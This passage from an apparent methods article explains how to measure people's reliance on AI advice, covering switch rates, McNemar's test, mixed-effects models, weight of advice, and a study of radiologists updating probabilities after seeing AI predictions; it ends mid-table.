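decisions right at the end = 540 + 260 × RAIR + 110 × RSR

Each percentage point of RAIR adds 2.6 correct decisions, and each point of RSR adds 1.1. A participant who always copied the AI would therefore make 53 more correct decisions than these participants, even though her RAIR of 100% and RSR of 0% look much worse than their 50% and 70%.

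Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced that answer.

| | Answer only | Answer with highlighting |
|---|---|---|
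| Errors corrected when the AI was right (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Correct answers kept when it was wrong (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Initial accuracy | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The researchers take the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But there were only two options, so participants who did not keep a correct answer must have switched. Without highlighting, they switched on about 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 30% of those where it was right. They could barely tell good advice from bad and did not switch very often. With highlighting, the two rates were 31% and 39%, which looks more like discernment. The gap between the rates grew by nearly 7 points, but each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so that growth could easily be chance.

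### Three or more options

If a question has two options and a participant's first answer differs from the AI's, one of the two answers is right, and her final answer must be one of them. With three or more options, both answers can be wrong, and she can switch to a third.

When a question has more than two options, the participant and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose that the 1,000 decisions had four options each, and that in 50 of the 90 cases where neither was right, the participant and the AI had chosen different wrong answers. There would be 420 disagreement cases instead of 370. If participants switched on 20 of the extra 50, they would replace one wrong answer with another. Those switches would count towards the switch rate but not towards either of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios.

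Participants can also switch to a third answer. If 7 of the 77 people who resisted wrong advice had instead switched from their correct answer to a wrong answer the AI hadn't suggested, RSR would fall from 70% to 64%. Overreliance would still be 30%, because the number of people who followed the AI would be the same. Researchers should report third answers separately instead of assuming that everyone who gave up a correct answer was following the AI.

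Agreement also means more when there are more options. Two people guessing at random will agree half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a quarter of the time when there are four choices, so it makes little sense to compare agreement rates between tasks with different numbers of options.

### Testing whether accuracy changed

The standard test for a change between two paired yes-or-no scores is McNemar's test. It ignores the 837 decisions that were right both times or wrong both times, and asks whether the other 163 lean in one direction. If the advice made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

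(130 − 33)² / (130 + 33) = 57.7

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this one is overwhelming. The net gain is 9.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 12. (Some of the 163 changes might have happened without the AI, which the test cannot detect.)

The result can be significant even if participants switch to the AI's answer at random. If they had done so in 44% of disagreements, they would have corrected about 115 errors and introduced about 48, because the AI was right in most disagreements. The test statistic would have been about 27, and accuracy would have risen by 6.6 points. The actual gain was 3.1 points larger because participants switched more often when the AI was right (50%) than when it was wrong (30%). To test whether participants can tell good advice from bad, a researcher has to compare these two rates.

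McNemar's test also assumes that the 1,000 decisions are independent, as they would be if 1,000 people each judged a different case. But in most studies, each person judges many cases. Suppose 50 people each judge the same 20 cases. Some people are more easily persuaded than others, so each person's 20 answers tend to be similar. Answers to the same case also tend to be similar, because the AI's mistakes are more convincing on some cases than on others.

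If differences between people account for a tenth of the variation in how correctness changes, and differences between cases account for another tenth, the true standard error is 2.8 times the one used in the test. The confidence interval for the 9.7-point gain then runs from about 3 to 16. The estimate of overreliance is even less reliable. An AI that is right 80% of the time is wrong on only 4 of the 20 cases, so all 110 decisions in which only the participant was right come from those four. A single unusually persuasive error could determine the result, even if the study recruited another 500 people.

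### Models for many people and many cases

A simple remedy is to calculate a score for each participant and then compare the scores. Tsuchiya and Baba did this with t-tests and related methods. It accounts for the similarity of answers from the same person, but not of answers to the same case. It also works badly when people have few relevant cases, because a person with one case counts as much as a person with ten, and a person with none has no score. When three AIs unanimously gave wrong advice about reoffending, participants' average RSR was 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.51. Scores between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if almost everyone scores exactly 0 or 1, so most participants probably had just one or two relevant cases.

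A mixed-effects logistic model uses the individual decisions instead. In its simplest form, for disagreement cases only, it is:

log-odds of switching = a + b × (AI right) + person effect + case effect

The odds are the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching. The coefficient *b* measures how much more readily people switch when the AI is right. The person effect is high for people who switch a lot, and the case effect is high for cases where many people switch. Statisticians call these effects "crossed" because each person sees many cases and many people see each case. According to *A comparison of methods for the analysis of binomial proportion data* (2016), mixed logistic models are perhaps the most rigorous choice for repeated yes-or-no answers, but they are fairly complex.

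Leaving out the case effect can be a serious mistake. Suppose people hardly differ, but the case effects have a standard deviation of 1. If people switch half the time on a typical case, they will switch 73% of the time on a case one standard deviation above it and 27% of the time on a case one standard deviation below. A model that allowed only for differences between people would miss nearly all of this variation.

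*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, shows how to test whether an intervention makes people more discerning. Its statistical model includes an interaction, a term that lets the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI depend on whether the AI was right. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the AI was not detectably different when the AI was right and when it was wrong (p = 0.387). The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

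Models with crossed effects sometimes fail to converge. *(De)Noise* (2024), in which people judged apartments, therefore first fitted a model with only person effects and used its estimates as starting values for the full model. It also compared the results with those of a simpler regression whose standard errors allowed for both kinds of similarity. This comparison is a sensible check for an advice study too.

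Another common method, generalized estimating equations (GEE), estimates the average response and adjusts the standard errors for repeated answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used GEE on 206 disagreement cases from 27 people, grouping answers by person, to test whether the link between initial confidence and willingness to switch differed between two types of AI support. The odds ratio was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.59, so the data are compatible with a sizeable difference in either direction. GEE standard errors also tend to be too small with so few people, and this analysis did not account for similarity between answers to the same case.

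When a question has three or more options, the outcome can be whether a participant kept their answer, switched to the AI's or chose a third answer. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) describes an extension of logistic regression for such outcomes, which compares the probability of each category with that of a reference category. The natural reference category is keeping the original answer.

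### When people disagree with the AI on different cases

Without initial answers, a researcher cannot identify the cases where a person disagreed with the AI before seeing its advice. In studies with separate groups, Berger and colleagues therefore inferred the switch rate by comparing advised and unadvised people on each case. If 40% of unadvised people disagree with the AI and 30% of advised people do, disagreement is lower by 10 of the 40 points, so the inferred switch rate is 25%. The method is rough. In the study of deceptive hotel reviews, only five unadvised people judged each review, so one person's answer moved the baseline by 20 points. When advised people agreed with the AI less than unadvised people did, Berger and colleagues set the rate for that case to zero. Chance differences therefore count only when they raise the rate, which can produce a positive switch rate even if nobody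 follows the advice. They also used zero when all the unadvised people agreed with the AI, which lowers the average.

Even when initial answers are recorded, a difference in switch rates can be hard to interpret, because groups may disagree with the AI on different kinds of cases. Suppose novice and expert doctors both switch in 60% of disagreements about blurry scans and 20% of disagreements about clear ones. Novices disagree with the AI on 50 blurry scans and 50 clear ones, so they switch 40 times out of 100, or 40%. Experts disagree on 40 blurry scans and 10 clear ones, so they switch 26 times out of 50, or 52%. The experts' rate is higher only because a larger share of their disagreements are about blurry scans.

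Random assignment prevents this only if the groups also have comparable disagreements with the AI. Their disagreements will be comparable on the first case if participants answer before the groups are treated differently and the AI gives both groups the same answers. After that, one group may learn more from its advice and start to disagree on different cases. The AI's answers may also differ between groups by design. When predicting reoffending, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants agreed more often with a majority of five AIs than with a single one. Their average agreement and switching rates imply that they initially disagreed with the single AI roughly 30% of the time and with the majority roughly 25% of the time. More than half of the 5-point rise in final agreement therefore seems to have occurred because the majority's answers were closer to what participants already thought.

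Comparing switch rates on the same cases with the same advice solves much of this problem, and a model with case effects works similarly. In a randomized experiment, researchers can also compare switches as a share of *all* cases. This share depends on both how often people disagree with the advice and how readily they then switch, but the comparison is fair because each group's denominator includes every case.

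### A rational decision-maker as the standard

The measures described so far count following the AI as a mistake whenever its answer turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this standard has no proper statistical basis, because nobody knows in advance which answers will be wrong. If an AI is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of case and a doctor is right 60%, the doctor should follow the AI on those cases, even though she will sometimes be wrong as a result.

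They point out that the usual definition can also lead to contradictions. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to be relying on it too little. Yet researchers who examine the errors in such studies often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much. The definition also treats all mistakes alike, whether the participant and the AI were about equally likely to be right or one was clearly more likely to be.

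Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, which is the switch rate. They compare this rate with that of a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's initial answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often the person and the AI are each right on similar cases. The rational decision-maker chooses the answer with the better expected result. People over-rely if they switch more often than this decision-maker does and under-rely if they switch less often.

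To calculate her score, we need to know what information was available. Suppose the AI in the invented example shows whether its confidence is high or low, and the 370 disagreement cases divide up like this:

| AI's confidence | Disagreement cases | AI right | Participant right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 270 | 230 | 40 |
| Low | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The rational decision-maker follows the AI when its confidence is high and keeps the participant's answer when it is low. She switches in 270 of 370 disagreements, or 73%. Participants switch in only 44%, so they under-rely on the AI. She still accepts wrong advice 40 times and rejects right advice 30 times. Her RSR is only 64%, lower than the participants' 70%, and because she has made the best possible use of the information, an RSR of 100% is the wrong target here.

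Guo and colleagues use four scores to find out where people lose accuracy:

| Decision-maker | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the better source, here the AI (baseline) | 800 |
| Rational decision-maker (benchmark) | 840 |
| Rational, but allowed only 163 switches | 765 |
| Participants | 747 |

The third decision-maker switches as often as the participants did but uses all 163 switches on high-confidence cases. The 75 decisions between 840 and 765 are the *reliance loss*, which comes from switching too rarely. The 18 between 765 and 747 are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from switching on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the 40 decisions between the baseline and the benchmark, which gives about 1.9 and 0.4. Because the reliance loss is larger, a designer should first try to make these participants more willing to follow the AI, for instance by telling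 them how accurate it is.

Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse earlier experiments, and some of the conclusions changed. Bansal and colleagues had given people questions from a law school entrance exam and suspected that explanations failed to help because they caused overreliance. The reanalysis found that people did rely on the AI too much, but that this lowered their scores far less than accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the rational decision-maker scored barely higher than the AI alone. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and AI together outperforming the AI, whatever explanations it tested. Advised participants in these two studies gave no initial answer, so how much of their loss came from each cause is less certain than in a before-and-after study.

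The benchmark has its own problems. It is easy to calculate when the only information is high or low confidence, but every hotel review is different, and nobody can observe how often people or the AI are right on a review that appears only once. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the observed results as the true probabilities. This gives the rational decision-maker something close to hindsight, which is what they object to in the usual definition. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. The framework also doesn't let the decision-maker choose any answer other than the person's or the AI's.

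There is a case for keeping the older measures alongside the new one. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it matters ethically whether an AI's advice caused a person's error or the person would have made it anyway. A hospital will want to know how many correct diagnoses its doctors gave up after seeing the AI's advice, even if each decision to follow it was reasonable. The older measures are still the norm. All three approaches in Raees and Papangelis's review assess reliance by whether the AI was right.

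### Separating willingness from discernment

Berger and colleagues use Guo and colleagues' disagreement-only definition but measure discernment in a way that requires no rational benchmark. They borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Let H be the switch rate when the AI is right and F the switch rate when it is wrong. Then

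d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 30% becomes −0.52). The first quantity, d′, is 0 if people switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, and rises as they get better at telling the difference. The second, c, is positive if they are generally reluctant to switch and negative if they are eager to. In the invented example, H is 50% and F is 30%, so d′ is 0.52 and c is 0.26. The pooled rates from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, 34% and 20%, give a similar d′ of 0.43 but a c of 0.63. On average, real participants were about as discerning as the invented ones and a good deal more stubborn.

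The two quantities can suggest different remedies. In the hotel review data, the AI was 87% accurate and people on their own were 51% accurate, so people could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. When judging the sentiment of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. Their willingness to switch was already about right, and only better discernment would have helped much.

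*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the same theory to the original question instead of the advice, and argues that people using two different systems can be equally accurate and agree with the AI equally often, yet require different amounts of evidence before they say yes. Suppose two groups of doctors each read 100 scans with a tumour and 100 without. One group finds 85 tumours and raises 35 false alarms, and the other finds 65 and raises 15. Both are right on 150 of 200 scans, but the second group misses more than twice as many tumours. None of the measures in the 1,000-decision example would reveal this, because they record only whether an answer was right. A researcher who expects one type of error to be worse should therefore calculate those measures separately for cases where the correct answer is yes and cases where it is no.

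Another recent approach measures how much useful information people leave unused. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of an AI's output as the improvement it would bring to someone who used it optimally, which may be more than real people gain from it. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) turn a similar idea into a measure they can calculate from people's decisions. They measure how much better a rational person could do with both the decisions and the AI's answers than with the decisions alone.

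In the invented example, participants still disagree with the AI on 207 cases at the end, and the AI is right on 130 of them. Someone who saw both sets of answers, but had no information about confidence, would side with the AI on all 207 and raise accuracy from 74.7% to 80%. Participants could therefore have gained another 5.3 points of accuracy from the AI's answers. This figure would be zero if they had made full use of those answers. The measure does not require initial answers, so it also works in studies with concurrent advice. It cannot show how participants reached their decisions or which of them changed their minds.

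## Measuring movement when answers are numbers or probabilities

A count of switches misses partial movement, so for numerical answers researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a participant estimates that a city's grant programme will get 100 applications, the AI forecasts 160, and her final answer is 124. Her estimate rose by 24, out of a gap of 60 between her first answer and the AI's forecast, so the weight of advice is 24/60, or 0.4. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had adopted 160. It is negative when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they go past it.

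According to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, the average weight given to advice in experiments is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. Psychologists call this low weighting egocentric discounting, because people seem to value their own opinion too highly. Schultze et al. (2019) take 0.5 as the correct weight when a participant and a single advisor are equally expert.

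An AI may be much better or worse than the participant, so a study of AI advice needs a different benchmark. If neither tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the AI's answer is s²/(s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the participant's errors and a is that of the AI's. With typical errors of 20 and 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the same cases mislead both, the best weight rises to 1 and the participant should copy the AI's answer. A researcher therefore cannot tell whether a weight of 0.4 is too low or too high without knowing how accurate both are and how strongly their errors are correlated.

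### When the ratio breaks down

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Distance to advice | Movement | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 124 | 60 | 24 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 200 | 170 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 102 | 105 | 2 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The participant in the third row changed her answer by only 5, but she has by far the highest weight because the advice was so close to her initial answer. The three defined weights average 1.20, which suggests that people typically overshoot the advice, but the average falls to 0.55 without the third row.

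The weight in the fourth row is undefined because the distance is zero. The advice may still have affected this participant by making her more certain. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, treat such gains in confidence as a second way of using advice. To detect them, researchers have to ask for a confidence rating with both answers.

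Researchers usually deal with extreme ratios by dropping cases where the advice was very close to the initial answer, by cutting every weight to the range from 0 to 1, or both. Cutting the 2.50 to 1 brings the average in the table down to 0.70. But this also hides real behaviour. If half the participants move halfway towards the advice and the other half move equally far away from it, the average weight is 0. After cutting, it is 0.25, and nobody reading the result would know that half the participants had recoiled from the advice. (Random changes of mind also inflate a cut average.)

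Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed weights of up to 5 in either direction. Their participants answered questions such as whether a comment was sarcastic by placing a marker on a scale from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other. Someone who leans towards sarcasm and learns that the AI leans the same way may reasonably end up more confident than the AI. With a limit of 1, she would get the same weight as someone who copied the AI's answer.

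These choices matter little if the advice is usually far from people's initial answers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports average weights under eight combinations of rules, which varied the minimum distance from just above zero to 10 units on a scale of 0 to 1,000, with and without cutting. The average for the company's AI was always 0.38 or 0.39. Results in other studies could easily be more sensitive to these rules, so researchers should fix their rules before seeing the data and publish the results under a few alternatives.

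### People who choose and people who average

Two groups can give advice the same average weight of 0.5 and still differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose everyone's initial answer is 100, the advice is 160 and the truth is 130. If everyone in one group moves halfway to the advice, all their final answers are exactly right. If half the people in the other group ignore the advice and half adopt it fully, all their final answers are wrong by 30.

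Real data usually contain both kinds of response. In the three sets of experiments that Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed, the weights had three peaks, with one at 0, one at 1 and one in between. They therefore use a "dual hurdle" model, which splits the response into two stages. First, the participant declines the advice, adopts it or compromises. If she compromises, she then decides how far to move. One regression estimates the probability of each first-stage choice, and another estimates the average weight among people who compromise. The overall average is then:

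average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × their average weight

Suppose 40% of participants decline the advice, 10% adopt it, and 50% compromise with an average weight of 0.4. The overall average is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. A designer then adds explanations, and the average rises to 0.4. More people may now be considering the advice, with the share who decline falling from 40% to 15% and the share who compromise rising to 75%. Or the same people may be compromising with a higher average weight of 0.6. The average is 0.4 in both cases, but in the second, the explanations have not changed the answers of the 40% who ignore the AI.

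Applying the model has changed the interpretation of some earlier results. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a person. In the reanalysis, this difference arose in the first stage, because people were more likely to adopt an algorithm's number outright. Those who compromised moved no further towards an algorithm's number than towards a person's.

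Vodrahalli and colleagues showed people identical advice labelled as coming from an AI or from humans, and counted a response as changed if they moved the marker by at least 3.5% of the scale. When judging incomes, paintings and photographs of cities, people changed their answers more often if the advice was labelled as AI. The reverse was true for sarcasm, which 80% of participants thought humans were better at recognising. When people did change an answer, the label made little difference to how far they moved it.

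How common each response is depends on the study. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) applied the dual hurdle model to over 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A researcher should therefore plot the weights before reporting an average. The hurdle model doesn't cover answers that move away from the advice or past it, so the researcher has to drop or recode them and should report how many there are.

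### Estimating the weight by regression

Instead of calculating a ratio for every case, a researcher can estimate one weight, w, from all cases together:

final answer = (1 − w) × initial answer + w × advice + error

The best-fitting w is the sum of distance × movement over all cases, divided by the sum of the squared distances. For the four cases in the table, that is 8,450 / 13,604, or 0.62. Leaving out the troublesome third row still gives 0.62. The fourth row has a distance of zero, so it adds zero to both sums and doesn't cause a division by zero.

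The estimate is an average of the individual weights, with each case counted in proportion to its squared distance. A case where the advice is 100 away counts 100 times as much as one where it is 10 away. Close advice therefore can't distort the result, but a few distant cases can dominate it. If some questions have answers in the thousands and others in the tens, the questions with the larger answers will almost entirely determine the estimate. In that case, the researcher should put the questions on a common scale before fitting the model.

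*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* used both methods on the same data. The 69 participants, who took part as an assignment for a university course, played city managers and made forecasts such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The "AI" and "expert" recommendations were numbers that the researchers had fixed in advance. Each source appeared alone in two rounds:

| Source of advice | Regression weight (95% confidence interval) | Average weight of advice |
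|---|---|---|
| Company's AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The regression estimates suggest that people give advice more weight than their own forecasts and give the company's AI the most weight of any source, whereas the averages show them giving advice less weight than their own forecasts and the company's AI the least. Neither ranking is well established, because the confidence intervals overlap heavily, none of the differences between the averages is statistically significant, and each source was paired with different tasks.

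The two columns differ because regression gives more weight to rounds where the advice was far from the initial forecast. Suppose someone moves 20% of the way when the advice is 20 away and 70% of the way when it is 100 away. Her average weight is 0.45, but the regression weight is (400 × 0.2 + 10,000 × 0.7) / 10,400 = 0.68. Participants in the experiment must have tended to move a larger share of the way when the advice was further off, perhaps because they saw a large gap as a sign that their own forecast was poor.

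In other studies, regression could give the lower figure. Across six experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people gave less weight to advice very close to or very far from their initial answer than to advice at a moderate distance. Regression will give the lower figure if most of the advice in a study is moderately or very far away. The average weight describes how people respond to a typical piece of advice, while the regression weight is more informative about large disagreements. If the two differ much, researchers should also report the weight separately for near, moderate and distant advice.

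### Two sources, and advice that people have to fetch

Regression also works when people see several pieces of advice at once, where a single ratio would not make sense. In two rounds of the forecasting game, participants saw both AIs' recommendations. The best-fitting weights were 0.35 on their own initial forecast, 0.37 on the company's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. Someone who started at 400 and saw 500 from the company's AI and 600 from the personal AI would make a final forecast of about 140 + 185 + 168 = 493.

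The two AIs together received a weight of 0.65, the same as the company's AI received alone. The second AI may have reduced the first one's influence without reducing that of the participant's own judgment, although the tasks were again different. Separating the two weights also requires the AIs to disagree often. If they always recommended nearly the same number, no analysis could show which one people were following.

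Fitted weights can also help predict how people will respond to different advice. In some later rounds, the researchers placed the company's recommendation as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so that the two averaged to the true outcome. Suppose the outcome is 500, the personal AI says 560 and the company's AI says 440. With the weights above, someone who starts at 400 will finish at about 460, still 40 too low, mostly because her final answer depends partly on her first one. In the experiment, the average error was 24.9 with this kind of advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse, so this advice may not have helped.

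All these weights apply to advice that people saw. In another part of the game, participants had to type a code before time ran out to get the personal AI's recommendation. They got it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and they had ten seconds, and in 20% when it had ten characters and they had eight seconds. Twenty of the 69 participants never got it in the ten rounds that required a code. If participants who got the recommendation still gave it a weight of 0.55, the personal AI's average influence would have been about 0.28 with the short code and 0.11 with the long one. A company that measures only the weight people give to advice they see could greatly overestimate how much an optional tool affects decisions.

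### Letting the weight vary

A single regression weight can hide differences between people just as an average can. Rebholz (2023) describes a mixed-effects version, in which the weight for person i on case j is:

weight = overall weight + person effect + case effect + effects of any other factors

This model has the same structure as the crossed model for switches, but the person and case effects now change how much weight the advice has in the final answer. The researcher can test, without calculating a ratio for each case, whether the source of the advice or the participant's expertise raises that weight.

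*Time for an Update* (Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz, 2024) used such a model to study how 297 people revised their beliefs about psychological hypotheses after seeing made-up study results. The weight given to the results varied much more between people (standard deviation 0.24) than between hypotheses (0.05). People gave the results less weight on topics where they considered themselves knowledgeable. These figures may not carry over to AI advice, since the evidence was research findings, but if people differed that much in how they weigh AI advice, a single average would describe individuals poorly.

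The choice of model can affect the conclusion. Rebholz also reanalysed Logg and colleagues' data and found that laypeople gave algorithms more weight than human advisors, while experts made no distinction. Under Himmelstein and Budescu's model, both groups appeared more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright. Both findings could be correct if the experts' extra adoptions were too few to shift their average weight detectably, or if other responses offset them. The mixed-effects model assumes that weights vary smoothly around an average, so it can't represent people whose weights jump between 0 and 1.

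### Updating probabilities

The weight of advice is a poor guide when answers are probabilities. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 70% chance that a patient has a condition that half of all patients have, and the AI independently arrives at 70%. She now has two separate pieces of evidence for the condition, so her estimate should rise to about 84%. But the weight of advice is undefined, because the AI's answer is the same as her first one. If the AI had said 71%, a move to 84% would have a weight of 14.

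Percentage points also misrepresent how much evidence a change requires. Going from 50% to 59% raises the odds from 1 to about 1.4. Going from 90% to 99% is also a 9-point change, but it requires much stronger evidence because it raises the odds from 9 to 99.

Statisticians therefore work with log-odds, the logarithms of these odds. On this scale, a piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount wherever a person starts. Agarwal and colleagues used it to model how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own opinion:

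log-odds of final answer = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds of own answer

The weight b applies to the AI and d to the radiologist's own opinion. Both are 1 for someone who combines the two correctly. Agarwal and colleagues use the term automation neglect when b is smaller than d, and automation bias when b is larger.

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and for one patient the radiologist estimates a 30% chance and the AI predicts 50%. The AI's prediction is evidence for the condition because it is well above the 20% base rate. In log-odds, 50% is 0 and 20% is −1.39, so the AI's evidence is +1.39. The radiologist's 30% is −0.85. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence, adding +1.39 to −0.85 gives 0.54, which converts back to 63%.

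However, both estimates draw on the same X-ray. Suppose that for patients whom this radiologist puts at 30%, the AI usually gives about 60%, because it detects the same shadow on the lung but doesn't have the medical history that makes the shadow less worrying. For such a patient, an AI estimate of 50% is lower than usual and therefore slightly reassuring. If only 25% of the patients who get 30% from her and 50% from the AI have the condition, she should lower her estimate, even though the AI's is higher than hers. Agarwal and colleagues call the failure to allow for this overlap "signal dependence neglect".

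The table shows what her final answer would be under different ways of combining the two opinions. The third row uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated from real radiologists.

| How she combines the opinions | Weight on AI (b) | Weight on own opinion (d) | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for overlap, correct weights | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Allows for overlap, underweights the AI | 0.5 | 1 | 27% |
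| Ignores overlap, estimated weights | 0.26 | 0.88 | 40% |
| Ignores overlap, full weights | 1 | 1 | 63% |

In the third row, she moves from 30% to 40% after seeing advice of 50%. She has moved in the wrong direction, even though a weight of advice of 0.5 looks like a sensible compromise.

### What the radiologists did

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two weights from the designs in which radiologists judged the same patient with and without the AI. They first used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely a condition was, given both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided answers. They used this to work out how much the AI's prediction should have changed the radiologist's opinion. A radiologist's opinion can vary from one reading to the next, so they used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to correct for this.

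They then fitted three versions of the model to 11,420 observations. The last column measures how badly each version fits, so lower is better.

| Version | Weight on AI (b) | Weight on own opinion (d) | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for overlap on the condition in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Also uses opinions about the patient's other conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

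The first version fits much better than the others (p < 0.001 in both comparisons). The researchers conclude that radiologists give the AI too little weight and also treat its prediction as if it were independent of what they have already seen. The first conclusion is better supported, because the AI gets less weight than the radiologist's own opinion in every version. The second depends on comparing the three versions, which the researchers had not preregistered. It also assumes that the radiologists' reported probabilities capture everything their opinions share with the AI's prediction.

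Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so Agarwal and colleagues replaced every probability below 5% with 5% and every one above 95% with 95%. A radiologist who goes from 1% to 4% then appears not to have moved. Many answers about rare conditions may fall below 5%, so researchers who use this method should check whether a different limit changes the estimates.

### Why moving towards the AI can lower accuracy

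Moving towards advice makes a numerical answer more accurate only if the truth lies in that direction and the person doesn't go too far. Take the participant who went from 100 to 124 after seeing advice of 160. If the truth is 130, her error falls from 30 to 6. If it is 112, her error stays at 12, because she was 12 too low and is now 12 too high. If it is 95, her error grows from 5 to 29. In general, a person becomes more accurate if the weight of advice is above 0 but less than twice the fraction of the distance from the first answer to the advice at which the truth lies. When the truth is 112, that fraction is a fifth, so any weight above 0.4 makes her less accurate.

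The radiologists' answers also moved towards the AI's without becoming more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by the effect that ignoring the overlap would have. A minus sign means that the average error fell.

| Someone who ignores the overlap would | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change if combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the right way, but no further than she should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
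| Move the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Move the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The gains in the first group were large, but the losses in the other two, which are three times as numerous, cancelled them out. Weighted by group size, the actual changes come to about +0.002. Combining the opinions correctly would have reduced the average error by about 0.08, roughly a third of the error without the AI. The AI's predictions therefore contained plenty of useful information that the radiologists didn't turn into better answers.

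Underweighting the AI can't explain these losses by itself. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if someone weighs her own opinion correctly and her only mistake is to give the AI too little weight, its advice will never make her decisions worse, because she still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Of the other possible mistakes, ignoring the overlap best fits the data.

Encouraging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their answers less accurate. If the radiologist in the example gave both opinions full weight but still ignored the overlap, her answer would go from 40% to 63%, further from the correct answer of 25%. Unless training can correct the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the AI's prediction to decide who should handle each case. Under their best policy, either the AI or an unaided radiologist decides most cases, and only a few go to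 a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

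## Whether giving a first answer changes the response to advice

In Chen and colleagues' study, when radiologists disagreed with the AI about a prostate scan, they changed their diagnosis only about 20% of the time. Recording a diagnosis first may have made them less likely to change it. People may defend an answer they have committed to, or think harder about a case when they have to write an answer down. The radiologists might have followed the AI much more often if they had seen its outline from the start.

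Researchers have tested whether giving a first answer changes how people respond to advice by asking some people to answer before seeing the advice and showing it to others from the start. The results conflict, partly because most of these experiments also changed something besides when people saw the advice.

### How a first answer could matter

People may feel committed to their first answer, because switching means admitting a mistake, at least to themselves and perhaps to whoever reads the data. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers also learned from being asked for a first choice that the researchers could reliably track when a worker adopted the AI's recommendation. Making people aware of such tracking would be an unwanted side effect in most studies.

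People may also anchor on their own answer without feeling any need to defend it. Someone who starts at 100 and adjusts towards advice of 160 may stop at 124 simply because she began at 100.

People who see the advice from the start may instead anchor on the AI's answer. A radiologist who knows that the AI suspects a tumour in one corner of a scan will look there, and may find a shadow she would otherwise have ignored. In that case, the two groups differ because early advice influenced one of them, and answering first only protected the other from that influence.

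Finally, having to give an answer may make people put more effort into the case, which should help them to recognise wrong advice.

| Mechanism | When the AI is right, people who answer first | When the AI is wrong, people who answer first | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Follow it less | Follow it less | Weaker if people think of an answer but don't record it |
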